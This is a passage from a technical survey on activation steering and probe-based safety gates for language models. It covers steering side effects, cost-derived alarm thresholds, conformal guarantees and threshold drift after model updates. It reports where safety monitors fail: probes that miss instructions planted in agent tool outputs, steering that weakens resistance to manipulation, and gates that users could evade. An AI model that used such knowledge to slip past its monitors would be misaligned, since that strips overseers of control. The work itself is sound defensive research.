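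At extreme strengths, the steering vector is much larger than everything else in the residual stream. Because the model rescales the stream before the output layer, its predictions approach a fixed distribution that no longer depends on the prompt, so the loss levels off. In experiments on eleven language models, the loss curves mostly had these shapes. The theorem implies that steering always makes predictions worse on average, which is compatible with Yang and colleagues' finding that weak steering sometimes improves an individual metric.

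Taimeskhanov and colleagues derive a two-step search for the intervention strength. The developer first finds the largest strength that can be used before the text clearly degenerates, for example into a few repeated tokens. The developer then picks, from the strengths up to that maximum, the one that produces the most target behaviour while keeping the loss under a fixed limit.

Ong and colleagues applied the first step by accepting a range of steering strengths only if every sampled answer passed two checks. The unsteered model's perplexity on the answer, which measures how unexpected it finds the text, could rise by at most 20%, and the answer's unique-content ratio, a check for repetition, had to be at least 0.3. The highest acceptable strength ranged from 0.8 to 6% of the typical activation length in Gemma-3-4B, depending on the behaviour, and from 30 to 80% in Qwen. A strength that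 is safe for one behaviour can therefore be several times too high for another. The group had steered three behaviours in Gemma-3-4B at 2.5 times the limits it later measured, which may have inflated their side effects.

Many developers limit how far steering shifts a model's next-token predictions on unrelated text, as measured by KL divergence. Gupta and Gupta measured this divergence at five steering strengths when steering a small Qwen model to follow evidence in its prompt.

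| Strength | Chosen direction (nats) | Random direction (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.019 | 0.011 |
| 20 | 0.076 | 0.041 |
| 25 | 0.117 | 0.065 |
| 30 | 0.170 | 0.095 |
| 40 | 0.303 | 0.181 |

The chosen direction follows the square law almost exactly, since doubling the strength from 10 to 20 multiplies the divergence by 4. One measurement is therefore enough to estimate the highest strength that a limit on divergence allows. With a limit of 0.1 and a divergence of 0.076 at strength 20, the highest strength is 20 × √(0.1/0.076), or about 23. The square law eventually fails as strength increases, so the developer still has to test the model at the chosen strength.

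The 0.1-nat limit is a convention, and nothing special happens to this model at that point. The model's accuracy when answering from memory stayed close to the unsteered 31.6% up to strength 25, which is already over the limit, then fell to 29.8% at strength 30 and 28.2% at strength 40. A developer has to test how the limit relates to the behaviours that matter.

The effect on the target behaviour also needs measuring, because stronger steering does not always produce more of that behaviour. In Bas and Novak's experiments, trait scores typically peaked at low to moderate strengths and then fell, while coherence and relevance declined throughout. The distance between the positive and negative examples did not predict how well a behaviour could be steered (correlation −0.045). For a vegan persona, directions built from more examples could be used at higher strengths, so collecting more data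 may widen the range of usable strengths.

*Persona Dosing* (2026) describes a way to aim for a particular level of a trait instead of the maximum. The developer measures the trait at several strengths on calibration questions and fits a curve that never decreases. The developer then uses the smallest strength at which the curve reaches the target score. If it never does, the method reports the target as unreachable. The developer has to fit a new curve after any change to the steering controller's weights and test coherence separately.

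A fixed steering strength may still be too high for one prompt and too low for another. *Neural Procedural Memory* (2026) adapts the strength during generation, choosing from a short list the largest value that keeps the divergence between steered and unsteered predictions under a limit. This controls the disturbance on the text the model is writing, but the intended change to that text also counts towards the limit. The rule can therefore weaken steering where it is most needed.

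### What a KL budget on neutral text misses

A KL budget limits the total disturbance to the model's predictions without limiting the change in any particular behaviour. Luo and colleagues make this precise for small pushes. If κ is the budget, v the steering direction, F the Fisher information matrix and ∇s the gradient of some behaviour's score s, then

Δs ≈ √(2κ) · (v·∇s) / √(vᵀFv).

Two steering directions with the same budget κ can change a behaviour by different amounts or in opposite ways, because κ does not determine how a direction v aligns with the score gradient ∇s. In a sycophancy experiment, steering in one direction raised the score by 4.23 and steering in the exact opposite direction lowered it by 3.90, both at a divergence of about 0.1 nats.

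A direction may do something other than its label suggests, and a budget can't detect that either. Luo and colleagues reused their anti-sycophancy directions on 64 facts in two models and scored the answers in two ways. Steering improved the score in all four combinations of model and scoring method when the user asserted something false, but worsened it in three of the four when the user was right. In those three, the models seem to have become more likely to contradict the user whether or not the user was wrong. If the test had included only false assertions, the steering would have looked successful.

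Larger tests of safety behaviours also show that steering can have side effects even when divergence on ordinary instructions is low. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) compared five steering methods in three models and by default discarded every setting with a divergence above 0.1 on ordinary instructions. The remaining settings still substantially changed behaviours they were not meant to affect. For example, steering against hallucination shifted the models' agreement with political statements by up to 25 points to the right in one case and 28 points to the left in another. The divergence check may have missed such shifts because it covered only the first predicted token of each answer and because ordinary instructions rarely prompt a model to express political views.

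*Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering* (2026) proposes an internal measure instead. If steering changes an activation from h to x, the damage is the average of (f·(x − h))² over the directions f of all features other than the target. The method looks for the x that does the least damage while reaching the required alignment with the target. The measure counts changes that might not show up on neutral text, but it depends on which features the developer includes and does not show whether a change affects behaviour.

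Weaker resistance to deliberate misuse is the side effect that ordinary tests are most likely to miss. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé distinguish three things an intervention should preserve: general abilities, behaviours closely related to the target, and those related behaviours under unusual or hostile inputs. They steered models to stop refusing harmless requests. The models mostly kept their general abilities and still refused most plainly harmful requests, but they became easier to manipulate into giving harmful answers, even when the researchers designed the steering to preserve those refusals.

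Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Steering Externalities* that steering can weaken a model's resistance to misuse even when it has a harmless goal unrelated to refusal, such as a structured output format. A safety evaluation of the unsteered model therefore does not cover the steered one, and the developer has to repeat it with steering on at the strength users will get.

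## Setting the threshold for an automatic intervention

A gate applies an intervention only when a score, usually from a probe, exceeds a threshold. This can spare most requests the intervention's side effects, but only if the threshold is well chosen. If it is too low, the gate intervenes on many requests that were fine, and if it is too high, the gate misses many of the problems it should catch. The right threshold depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, how common the problem is and how often the intervention works, none of which can be determined from the probe's score alone.

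### Deriving the threshold from costs

Take a gate that steers a model towards "I don't know" when the model is likely to give a wrong answer. For a single request, the decision involves five quantities:

- p is the calibrated probability of a problem. Calibrated means that among all requests with p = 0.2, about 20% really are problems.
- e is the chance that the intervention fixes a real problem.
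- B is the benefit of a fix.
- H is the average harm to a request that was fine.
- C is a cost that the developer pays every time the gate acts, such as a delay or a human review.

Acting on a real problem gains eB on average, acting on a fine request loses H, and both cost C. The expected gain from acting is therefore

p·eB − (1 − p)·H − C,

which is positive when

p > (H + C) / (eB + H).

Only the ratios between B, H and C matter, so any common unit works. With B = 100, H = 5 and C = 1, the threshold depends strongly on how well the intervention works.

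| Chance that the intervention works (e) | Threshold for p |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6% |
| 0.5 | 11% |
| 0.1 | 40% |
| 0.05 | 60% |
| 0.01 | 100% |

Steering experiments can supply some of these numbers. In Sadeghi and Becker's abstention results for LLaMA, for example, e is about 0.44 for uncertain errors and 0.05 for confident ones, and the chance of losing a correct answer is 7%. If losing a correct answer counts as a harm of 70 on the same scale, H is about 5. The threshold is then 12% for uncertain errors and 60% for confident ones. With a single value of e averaged over both kinds of error, the gate would intervene too rarely on uncertain errors and too often on confident ones. The developer should also measure e on requests that trigger the gate, because the intervention may work better or worse on them than on problems in general.

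The formula comes from medicine. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, restate the classic version, in which a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). This is the formula above with e = 1 and C = 0. They also warn against counting the same risk twice, once in the probability and again in the benefit. If p is the probability that the model's answer will be harmful, B has to be the value of preventing a harmful answer. A developer could easily count the risk twice by setting B to the average damage per suspicious request, which already allows for the chance that the answer is harmless.

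Choosing the threshold that gives the fewest errors on a test set assumes that both kinds of error are equally bad. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, show how much this assumption can matter with a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. They put the benefit of detecting a cancer at 80 and the harm of unnecessary surgery at 5, which gives a threshold of 5/85, or 6%. The threshold with the fewest errors was 31%. It missed 12% of cancers, compared with 2% at the lower threshold, but flagged fewer benign tumours (15% instead of 39%).

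Different actions need different thresholds, even with the same probe. Sending a request to a slower but more accurate checker does little harm if the request was fine, so a developer can do that at a low threshold and reserve strong steering for a higher one.

### What a low base rate does to the alarms

Suppose 0.1% of requests have some serious problem, and a gate flags 80% of these and 1% of the others. Out of 100,000 requests, the gate correctly flags 80 of the 100 with the problem and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 without it. Only 80 of the 1,079 flagged requests, or about 7%, have the problem.

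The next table repeats the calculation for more common problems. The last two columns give the total gain per 100,000 requests, using the costs above.

| Requests with the problem | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms correct | Total gain, e = 0.5 | Total gain, e = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 80 | 999 | 7% | −2,074 | −5,274 |
| 1% | 800 | 990 | 45% | 33,260 | 1,260 |
| 10% | 8,000 | 900 | 90% | 386,600 | 66,600 |

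For the rarest problem, the gate does more harm than good even though the intervention works half the time. Only 7% of alarms are correct, below the 11% needed to justify acting. To break even at the same detection rate, the developer would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.65%. Even if a gate is beneficial overall, its threshold may be too low, because acting on the lowest-scoring alarms could still do more harm than good.

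Test sets can hide this problem because they often contain as many positive cases as negative ones. On such a set, 99% of this gate's alarms would be correct. A balanced set also makes the probe's probabilities too high for use where positives are rare. If a probe is calibrated on a balanced set, a score of 0.9 means odds of 9 to 1. When only one request in 1,000 is positive, Bayes' rule divides those odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 0.9%. Even a score of 0.992 would mean a probability of only 11%. This correction assumes that positive and negative cases each look the same in use as they did in the test set.

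### Why a high AUROC does not guarantee a usable threshold

AUROC gives equal weight to every comparison between a positive case and a negative one. But the performance of a gate with a 5% limit on false positives depends mostly on how the positive cases compare with the highest-scoring negatives.

Two detectors with the same AUROC can detect very different shares of problems at the same false-positive rate. For example, a detector that scores 8% of harmless cases above every problem and the other 92% below every problem has an AUROC of 0.92. At a 5% false-positive rate it detects nothing, because only harmless cases reach the threshold. A second detector that scores 84% of problems above every harmless case, with the remaining 16% scattered at random among the harmless ones, also has an AUROC of 0.92, but it detects about 85% of the problems at the same false-positive rate.

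Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, looked for such gaps in real monitors. The audit covered four tasks: recognising high-stakes requests, predicting whether a model will refuse, predicting whether an agent (a language model that carries out tasks by using tools) will obey an instruction an attacker has planted in a tool's output, and predicting whether a web agent will fail its task. For each task, Gao trained a probe, used separate harmless cases to set thresholds for false-alarm limits of 5% and 10%, and then ran the test without further changes. The table shows the monitors that use only activations.

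| Task | AUROC | Detected, 5% limit | Detected, 10% limit | Actual false alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests | 0.945 | 50% | 65% | 2% |
| Refusals | 0.934 | 72% | 78% | 9% |
| Planted instructions, last token | 0.803 | 5% | 53% | 19% |
| Planted instructions, average over tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| Web agent failures | 0.874 | No threshold | No threshold | No threshold |

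The monitor in the fourth row had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 positive cases at its 5% setting. The agent attempted each case ten times, and the AUROC compares individual attempts, while the detection rate counts whole cases. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance and therefore labels the test as insufficiently supported. Two more cases would hardly have changed the result, because with none of 38 caught, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate ends at about 9%. This monitor, which averages over tokens, was a secondary analysis, but the primary monitor, which reads only the last token, caught two of the 38.

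Activations still improved monitoring in the audit when combined with text. On high-stakes requests, a text-only monitor detected 38% at the 5% setting, and adding activations raised this to 64%. On refusals, adding activations raised detection from 61% to 72%. The planted-instruction test covered only one 7-billion-parameter model and one kind of attack, and Gao did not measure the downsides of false alarms or interventions.

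Training a monitor for a higher AUROC can make it a worse gate. In an exploratory test on refusals, Gao trained the monitor to do well at false-positive rates below 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but detection at the 10% setting rose from 78% to 81%, with fewer false alarms. However, Gao had seen the test results before trying this, and a similar attempt for the 5% setting lowered detection from 72% to 57%. Developers should therefore compare monitors at the false-positive rate they intend to use and confirm their choice on new data.

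### What counts as one alarm

An agent may take dozens of steps to complete a task, and a gate that checks every step has dozens of chances to interfere. If each step of a harmless task has a probability f of triggering the gate and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

With f = 5%, this gives a 23% chance of at least one false positive in five steps, 40% in ten and 64% in twenty. A developer who reports a 5% false-positive rate per step could therefore be intervening in two out of five harmless ten-step tasks.

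The steps of a real task are rarely independent. With a 5% false-alarm rate per step, the share of ten-step tasks with at least one false alarm can be anywhere from 5%, if the same tasks have false alarms at every step, to 50%, if no task has more than one. More data on single steps cannot show where in that range the true share falls. A limit of 0.5% per step would keep the share at or below 5% in every case, but it may be much stricter than necessary.

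Calibrating on the highest score in each whole task is better, since that score determines whether the gate ever acts. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) do the equivalent for a single output. They raise an alarm the first time a safety score falls below a fixed threshold, and they count a safe output as a false alarm if its score falls below the threshold at any step. For a steering gate that checks every token, the corresponding unit would be the whole answer.

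The choice of unit can change the result a lot. In the planted-instruction test, Gao's main unit was a case with ten attempts, which represents a system that may retry a task. When Gao later recalculated the results with one attempt per case, the text-only monitor detected 36% of positive cases at the 5% setting, compared with 5% for ten attempts. The single-attempt figure is based on only 14 positive cases. Even so, a developer cannot use the ten-attempt result to predict how the monitor will perform on a system that never retries, or the single-attempt result for a system that does.

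### How many harmless cases a guarantee needs

A developer can set the threshold at the highest score among m harmless calibration cases, so that the intervention runs only when a score exceeds it. None of those cases would trigger the intervention, but the false-positive rate on new cases could still be high if m is small.

Consider the 5% of all harmless cases with the highest scores. The threshold ends up too low only if none of the m calibration cases comes from this group. If the cases are independent, the probability of that is 0.95ᵐ. To be 95% confident of a rate of at most 5%, the developer therefore needs

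0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, or m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 ≈ 58.4,

which means at least 59 cases. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a 10% limit, 299 for a 1% limit and 2,995 for a 0.1% limit. The stricter limits are the relevant ones for rare problems, as the base-rate example showed.

Gao's web-agent test had only 23 independent harmless cases for calibration. The dataset had far more rows, but many belonged to the same task template, and repeated runs of one task don't count as independent cases. Twenty-three cases were too few for either limit, so the procedure set no threshold and the monitor never raised an alarm. Gao does not count the resulting false-alarm rate of zero as a success.

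Fifty-nine cases are enough to set a threshold, but the highest of 59 scores may be far above what the limit requires, and the gate then misses problems it could have caught. Gao had 69 calibration cases in the high-stakes task. At the 5% limit, the monitor flagged only 1% of harmless test cases and detected half of the positives. With more cases, the developer can let a few exceed the threshold. At that limit, the procedure allowed one out of 100 in the planted-instruction test and 11 out of 372 in the refusal test.

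The guarantee also requires the calibration cases to come from the same distribution as the cases in use. At the 10% setting in the planted-instruction test, the calibration data put the false-positive rate at no more than 8.9% with 95% confidence, but the last-token monitor flagged 14 of the 75 harmless test cases, or 19%. If both sets had come from the same distribution, the chance of a result this bad would have been about 0.2%. The test tasks must have differed from the calibration tasks in some way that mattered, even though both came from the same benchmark.

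### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control is a general method for choosing a threshold that keeps an average loss under a limit. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, proved that it works for any probe or model, however inaccurate. To limit false alarms to a rate α, a developer would apply it as follows:

1. Collect n harmless cases that played no part in training the probe, and record the highest score in each.
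2. For each candidate threshold, count the number k of cases that would trigger the gate.
3. Choose the lowest threshold for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The added 1 counts the next, unseen case as a false alarm. The proof relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the cases is equally likely. The new harmless case is therefore equally likely to have any rank among all n + 1 cases. If at most a fraction α of them can trigger the gate, the new case triggers it with probability at most α.

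With k = 0 and α = 5%, conformal risk control needs only 19 cases, not 59, because its guarantee is weaker. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, states that the guarantee is an average over both the calibration data and the new case. Some calibration sets can therefore give a threshold that is too low, and others one that is too high, as long as the average meets the limit. With 19 cases, the chance that the developer's own threshold has a true rate above 5% is 0.95¹⁹, or 38%. With 100 cases, conformal risk control allows four of them to trigger the gate, and the chance of exceeding 5% is about 44%. Gao's rule allows one, and the chance is about 4%.

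Schirmer and colleagues compared both kinds of guarantee on maths problems and harmful conversations. Conformal risk control detected more wrong answers than the stricter version, as expected, because it raises an alarm more readily. They suggest using the stricter version when a single violation is costly and enough calibration data are available. A gate that keeps one threshold for months fits that description, because its developer draws the calibration data only once.

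*Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues, 2026) uses conformal risk control to set the threshold for an automatic intervention. A probe on the model's activations estimates the chance that the finished answer will be safe, and the method rejects any next token that brings this estimate below the threshold. Interventions that edit activations pose the same threshold problem, although this one only changes the choice of tokens. Conformal risk control limits the share of safe answers that the method alters, and in the paper's experiments the actual share closely followed the chosen limit.

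Such a guarantee can be weak. In one comparison on three datasets, Einbinder and colleagues set limits that allowed the filter to alter up to 45%, 85% and 65% of the answers that were already safe. The filter raised the share of harmless answers from 84% to 93.5%, from 76% to 93.5% and from 86% to 92.5%, respectively. They chose these limits to match a rival method, and also tested limits as low as 5%. An altered answer may still be good, since the filter only picks among tokens the model itself proposed. Limits that loose would be hard to defend for a strong steering vector.

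#### Assumptions and limits

The method requires a fixed probe. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains that exchangeability must hold after training is complete, so a developer who retrains the probe on the calibration cases loses the guarantee. Exchangeability also fails if users adapt their requests to get past the gate, or if the kind of requests the model receives changes.

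A monitor can stay within its false-positive limit on average but exceed it for some groups of cases. At the 5% setting in Gao's planted-instruction test, the text-only monitor had a false-positive rate of 2.7% overall but 14% on tasks that involved the messaging service Slack. A developer can calibrate a separate threshold for each group if each has enough cases. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) did this for each field of an agent's tool calls and stayed within the limit, whereas a threshold carried over from another type of attack exceeded it.

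Limiting false alarms also does not guarantee any particular detection rate. In tests by Schirmer and colleagues, a checker trained for the task caught nearly all harmful outputs in one dataset, while a general-purpose checker caught less than 80% in another. On maths problems, they also tried the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to obtain. With a false-alarm limit of about 30%, this method caught roughly half of the wrong answers, while a separate model trained to check each step caught more than 90%.

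The standard method also needs a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. The number of false alarms meets this condition because raising the threshold can only reduce it, but the total harm with a gate in place can rise or fall, because a higher threshold prevents some harm and allows other harm. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that when a loss can move in both directions, its average under the standard method can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value, whatever limit the developer sets.

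The share of alarms that are correct can go up or down as the threshold rises, so a developer who wants at least 11% of alarms to be correct needs a method that allows for this. Angelopoulos (2026), in *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, studies a closely related problem, in which a model answers only when it is confident enough and the error rate among its answers must stay below a limit. The guarantee gets looser the more a single calibration case can shift the chosen threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) reaches a compatible result for a fixed list of candidate thresholds, but the calibration set must be large relative to the list.

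Some targets are out of reach for any threshold. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, considers a system that withholds doubtful outputs. If a fraction μ of all outputs is wrong and at most a fraction α of the released ones may be, the system has to withhold at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of its outputs, even with a perfect detector. With 24% errors and a 10% target, that is about 16%. The same minimum applies to a gate that replaces wrong answers with "I don't know". A developer can therefore check whether a target is realistic before training a probe.

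### Fixed cut-offs for legibility

Interpretability researchers also use cut-offs for legibility and similar measures, such as Billa's 0.1 for logit-lens accuracy or the cosine of 0.80 in the protocol for removing a direction. We can't use these cut-offs directly in the cost formula, because legibility is neither the probability of a problem nor the probability that an intervention fixes it.

Experiments could connect legibility to the second of these. Solving the formula for e gives the lowest success rate that justifies acting:

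e > ((1 − p)·H + C) / (pB).

With the same costs as before, the intervention has to work at least 7% of the time when the probability of a problem, p, is 50%, 25% of the time when p is 20%, and 55% of the time when p is 10%. So the right cut-off would depend on p as well as the costs, even if a developer knew exactly how legibility relates to success.

A developer can reject a gate signal whose AUROC is indistinguishable from 0.5 without weighing missed harmful requests against unnecessary interventions. The test must have been large enough to detect a useful difference. If a probe scores harmful and harmless requests alike, a gate based on it acts on a random selection of requests. However bad each kind of error is, that gate will do no better than the better of always intervening and never intervening. This argument justifies requiring an AUROC above 0.5, but not a higher cut-off such as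 0.9. It also doesn't apply to choosing a steering direction, because a direction that detects harmful requests poorly can still steer well.

It is also unnecessary to know exactly how harmful each kind of error is if every plausible estimate leads to the same decision. Wynants and colleagues recommend asking how many false positives people would accept for each true positive, then reporting results for the whole range of answers. In their cancer example, reasonable thresholds run from 1% to 50%. A tumour with a predicted risk of 70% is above all of them, so nobody has to agree on one. The exact threshold is also unimportant when it falls in a wide gap in the data, as the 0.80 cosine cut-off does, at least until a new behaviour falls in that gap.

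Other fixed cut-offs are chosen for practical reasons, without stating how much harm each kind of error does. A team that can review 50 alarms a day may set the threshold to produce about 50. *A roadmap to implementing machine learning in healthcare* describes a hospital programme that shows clinicians, for several thresholds, the number of alerts, the share that are correct and the share of cases detected, and lets them choose what they can handle. This is sensible when staff time is the main constraint. An automatic intervention isn't limited by staff time, so capacity is no reason to cap the number of interventions.

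A fixed number can also serve as a default until better evidence exists. *Is now the time to rethink risk thresholds in cancer referral guidelines?* criticises the use of a single 3% risk threshold for referring patients, because costs and benefits differ between cancers, but accepts that a fixed threshold may be acceptable where no evidence supports an alternative. A default is easiest to justify when mistakes do little harm. If a legibility cut-off only decides which sites to test first, a wrong cut-off leads to a few wasted or missed experiments, whereas one that switches on an intervention for real users can harm them at every false alarm.

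A developer who adopts a default can still work out which costs it implies. With C = 0, a threshold t on the probability of a problem is right only if

H / (eB) = t / (1 − t).

The 3% referral threshold implies that finding one cancer is worth about 32 unnecessary referrals. A gate that acts only when a calibrated probe is 90% sure implies that the harm of intervening on a harmless request is nine times the expected benefit of intervening on a real problem. Few developers would defend that ratio for a gate against dangerous answers.

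## Whether a threshold carries over to new inputs, updates and models

Developers often set a gate's threshold once and keep it even as the model is updated and users send new kinds of requests. If the probe's scores shift, the gate can start to intervene far too often or far too rarely, and the probe's AUROC may not show the problem.

### How every score can shift without changing AUROC

If an update to the model adds the same vector d to every activation, every score from a linear probe with weights w changes by w·d. The ranking of the requests, and therefore AUROC, stays the same, but harmless requests can cross a fixed threshold, which changes the false-positive rate.

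For example, suppose the scores of harmless and harmful requests each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the mean is 0 for harmless requests and 3 for harmful ones. A threshold of 2.33 then gives a false-positive rate of 1%.

| Change to every score | False-positive rate | Harmful requests detected | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0% | 75% | 0.983 |
| +1 | 9.2% | 95% | 0.983 |
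| −1 | 0.04% | 37% | 0.983 |

### Frozen thresholds after a model update

Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured how often this happens with real updates. They trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts in open-weight models with up to 9 billion weights, and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced each model with a later public version and kept the probe and threshold unchanged. They tested 16 updates and repeated two of them on a second dataset, for 18 tests in total.

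The false-positive rate at least doubled in ten of the 18 cells, fell by more than half in one and changed less in the other seven. AUROC changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of the 18. The table shows six of them. Its last two rows use a different dataset, on which the probes detect more.

| Update | False-positive rate, after ÷ before | Detected before (%) | Detected after (%) | AUROC before | AUROC after |
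|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 | 39.6 | 79.1 | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 | 41.3 | 68.1 | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, base to instruct | 1.6 | 37.1 | 42.7 | 0.909 | 0.913 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training step | 1.06 | 83.1 | 83.5 | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 73.8 | 36.5 | 0.978 | 0.973 |

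The largest rise came from replacing the base version of Mistral 7B, which only continues text, with the version trained to follow instructions. The false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The 17.4 in the table is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs from the ratio of these two rates.) In the last row, the opposite happened and the probe lost half of its detections.

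Eight of the ten large rises were in the first group of updates, most of which turned a base model into an instruct model. The second group consisted mostly of updates to models that already followed instructions, and only three of its nine cells changed by a factor of two or more. But Shire and Kim also formatted the prompts differently in the two groups, so they can't attribute the difference to the kind of update. The results also depend on which activations the probe uses. Three of the nine cells in the second group changed category when Shire and Kim used the activation at the last position instead of an average over tokens.

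Even a small update can make a threshold unreliable. Shire and Kim fine-tuned the base Mistral model on three datasets and found the largest errors after only 25 training steps, the shortest run they tried. At that point, the false-positive rate at the worst layer was 21 times its target after training on one safety dataset, compared with 1.6 times after training on general instructions. The safety training moved harmless prompts slightly towards the probe's harmful side. This shift was almost perpendicular to the probe's direction, with a cosine of about 0.04, but it was large enough that its small component along that direction raised the false-positive rate. Each dataset had only one training run.

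A threshold may not carry over even when two models have similar activations. Between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, a standard measure of activation similarity was at least 0.99 out of 1 at every layer, yet the false-positive rate more than tripled.

### When updates do damage the ranking

AUROC is still worth checking, because some updates damage the ranking too. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested frozen probes after two common kinds of change. Quantisation, which stores the weights at lower precision, lowered AUROC by a median of 0.002 to 0.006. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small addition to the weights, lowered it by a median of 0.037, and by at least 0.05 in 43% of cases. The damage also depended on what the probe detected. Across all updates, AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of the tests of probes for private information, compared with 8% for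 probes that separated unsafe prompts from safe ones that resemble them.

Duan counts a probe as stale if its AUROC falls by at least 0.05 or ends up below 0.70. None of Shire and Kim's 18 cells met either criterion. Their LoRA experiments also showed much smaller drops in AUROC than Duan's, and they could not explain the difference.

The angle between the old and new directions for a concept is a poor substitute for either check. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), distilling a base model (training it to imitate another model) turned its direction for safety by 30 to 35 degrees. The base model's probe still worked on the distilled model, with AUROC changing by between −0.011 and +0.010. But Shire and Kim note that, at their default threshold, these probes flagged more harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

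Duan repaired stale probes by fitting a map from the new model's activations back to the old ones, which requires no labels. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair, but Duan defined success by AUROC, which measures how well a probe ranks inputs and doesn't depend on the threshold. When Shire and Kim tried the same approach with one type of map, the false-positive rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in every update they tested. With another type, it was off by that much in about half of the updates. A developer who repairs the ranking this way therefore still has to check the threshold.

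### Explaining the change with a mean and a spread

A constant shift is the simplest case, but updates can also make the scores more or less spread out. Shire and Kim's two-moment model allows for both. It takes each harmless prompt's old score s and predicts its new score as

s′ = μ₁ + (s − μ₀)·σ₁/σ₀,

where μ₀ and σ₀ are the mean and standard deviation of the harmless scores before the update, and μ₁ and σ₁ are the values afterwards. A prompt exceeds the threshold T after the update if its old score exceeded

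μ₀ + (T − μ₁)·σ₀/σ₁.

The update therefore has the same effect as moving the threshold on the old scores. In the earlier example, if the mean rises from 0 to 0.5 and the standard deviation from 1 to 1.2, a threshold of 2.33 on the new scores is equivalent to 1.52 on the old ones. The false-positive rate rises from 1% to 6.4%. The change in the mean alone would have raised it to 3.4%.

Shire and Kim recorded their predictions before testing the two-moment model on the second group of updates, at seven layers each. The model matched the change in the false-positive rate within a factor of 1.5 in 90.5% of the 63 cases, compared with 73% for a shift-only model. In many of these cases the rate hardly changed, which made them easy to match. Among the 22 cases with a larger change, the two-moment model succeeded in 17 and the shift-only model in 9. The two-moment model requires the post-update scores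 of the same prompts whose false-positive rate it predicts, so it can be used to explain a change after an update but not to forecast one before the update exists.

### Checking an update with stored harmless prompts

The same two quantities provide a check that a developer can run before releasing an update. The developer passes the harmless prompts that originally set the threshold through the new model and computes

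G = Φ̄((T − μ₁)/σ₁) / Φ̄((T − μ₀)/σ₀),

where Φ̄(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution above x. G estimates how many times higher the false-positive rate has become. In the example above, it is 6.4. The check raises a warning if G is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Shire and Kim compared this check with three others on 156 combinations of update and layer from the first group. They counted a combination as damaged if the false-positive rate on separate test prompts had at least doubled or had fallen by at least half.

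| Check | Damaged cases flagged (%) | Other cases cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC criteria | 1.9 | 100 |
| Estimated rate (G) | 91.8 | 89.8 |
| Count of stored prompts above the threshold | 93.6 | 88.6 |
| General test for any change in the scores | 96.6 | 54.3 |

Counting the stored prompts above the threshold worked about as well as the formula and does not assume that the scores are normally distributed. The general test found slightly more of the damage but raised a false warning in almost half of the undamaged cases. G did worse on the Qwen update than its average suggests, catching only about a third of the few damaged cases.

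The checks that use only harmless prompts don't measure detection of harmful prompts. To measure it, the developer also needs to run a set of labelled harmful prompts through the new model.

### Resetting the threshold

If the false-positive rate has changed, the developer can compute a new threshold from the updated model's scores on the stored prompts. Shire and Kim did this with 1,000 prompts for each of the nine cells in the first group. On other harmless prompts, the average false-positive rate returned to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. Using 1,000 new harmless prompts instead worked equally well.

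This repair changes neither the probe nor the model and requires no new labels. But the developer must have kept the prompts, not just their scores, and the prompts must resemble the harmless requests the gate will receive. Contaminated reference data can make the repair fail. A developer who needs a guarantee for the new threshold must apply the certified procedure described earlier to the new scores.

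Resetting the threshold doesn't always restore the old detection rate. In the Mistral update with the largest rise, detection had gone from 39.6% to 79.1% only because the gate was flagging many more prompts of every kind. After the reset, detection was 35.1%, slightly worse than before the update. In most of the other cells, it stayed close to the original rate or above it.

A rise in the false-positive rate like Mistral's matters most when the problem is rare. In the earlier example of a problem that occurs in 0.1% of requests, about 7% of the gate's alarms were correct. If the gate's false-positive rate rises from 1% to 15.12% and detection stays at 80%, 100,000 requests produce 80 correct alarms and about 15,100 false ones, so only 0.5% of the alarms are correct.

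The rise in the false-positive rate can also make a useful gate harmful. If the problem occurs in 1% of requests and the intervention works half the time, then under the costs used earlier, the gate produces a gain of 33,260 per 100,000 requests at the original false-positive rate but a loss of about 50,600 at the higher one.

### New kinds of input

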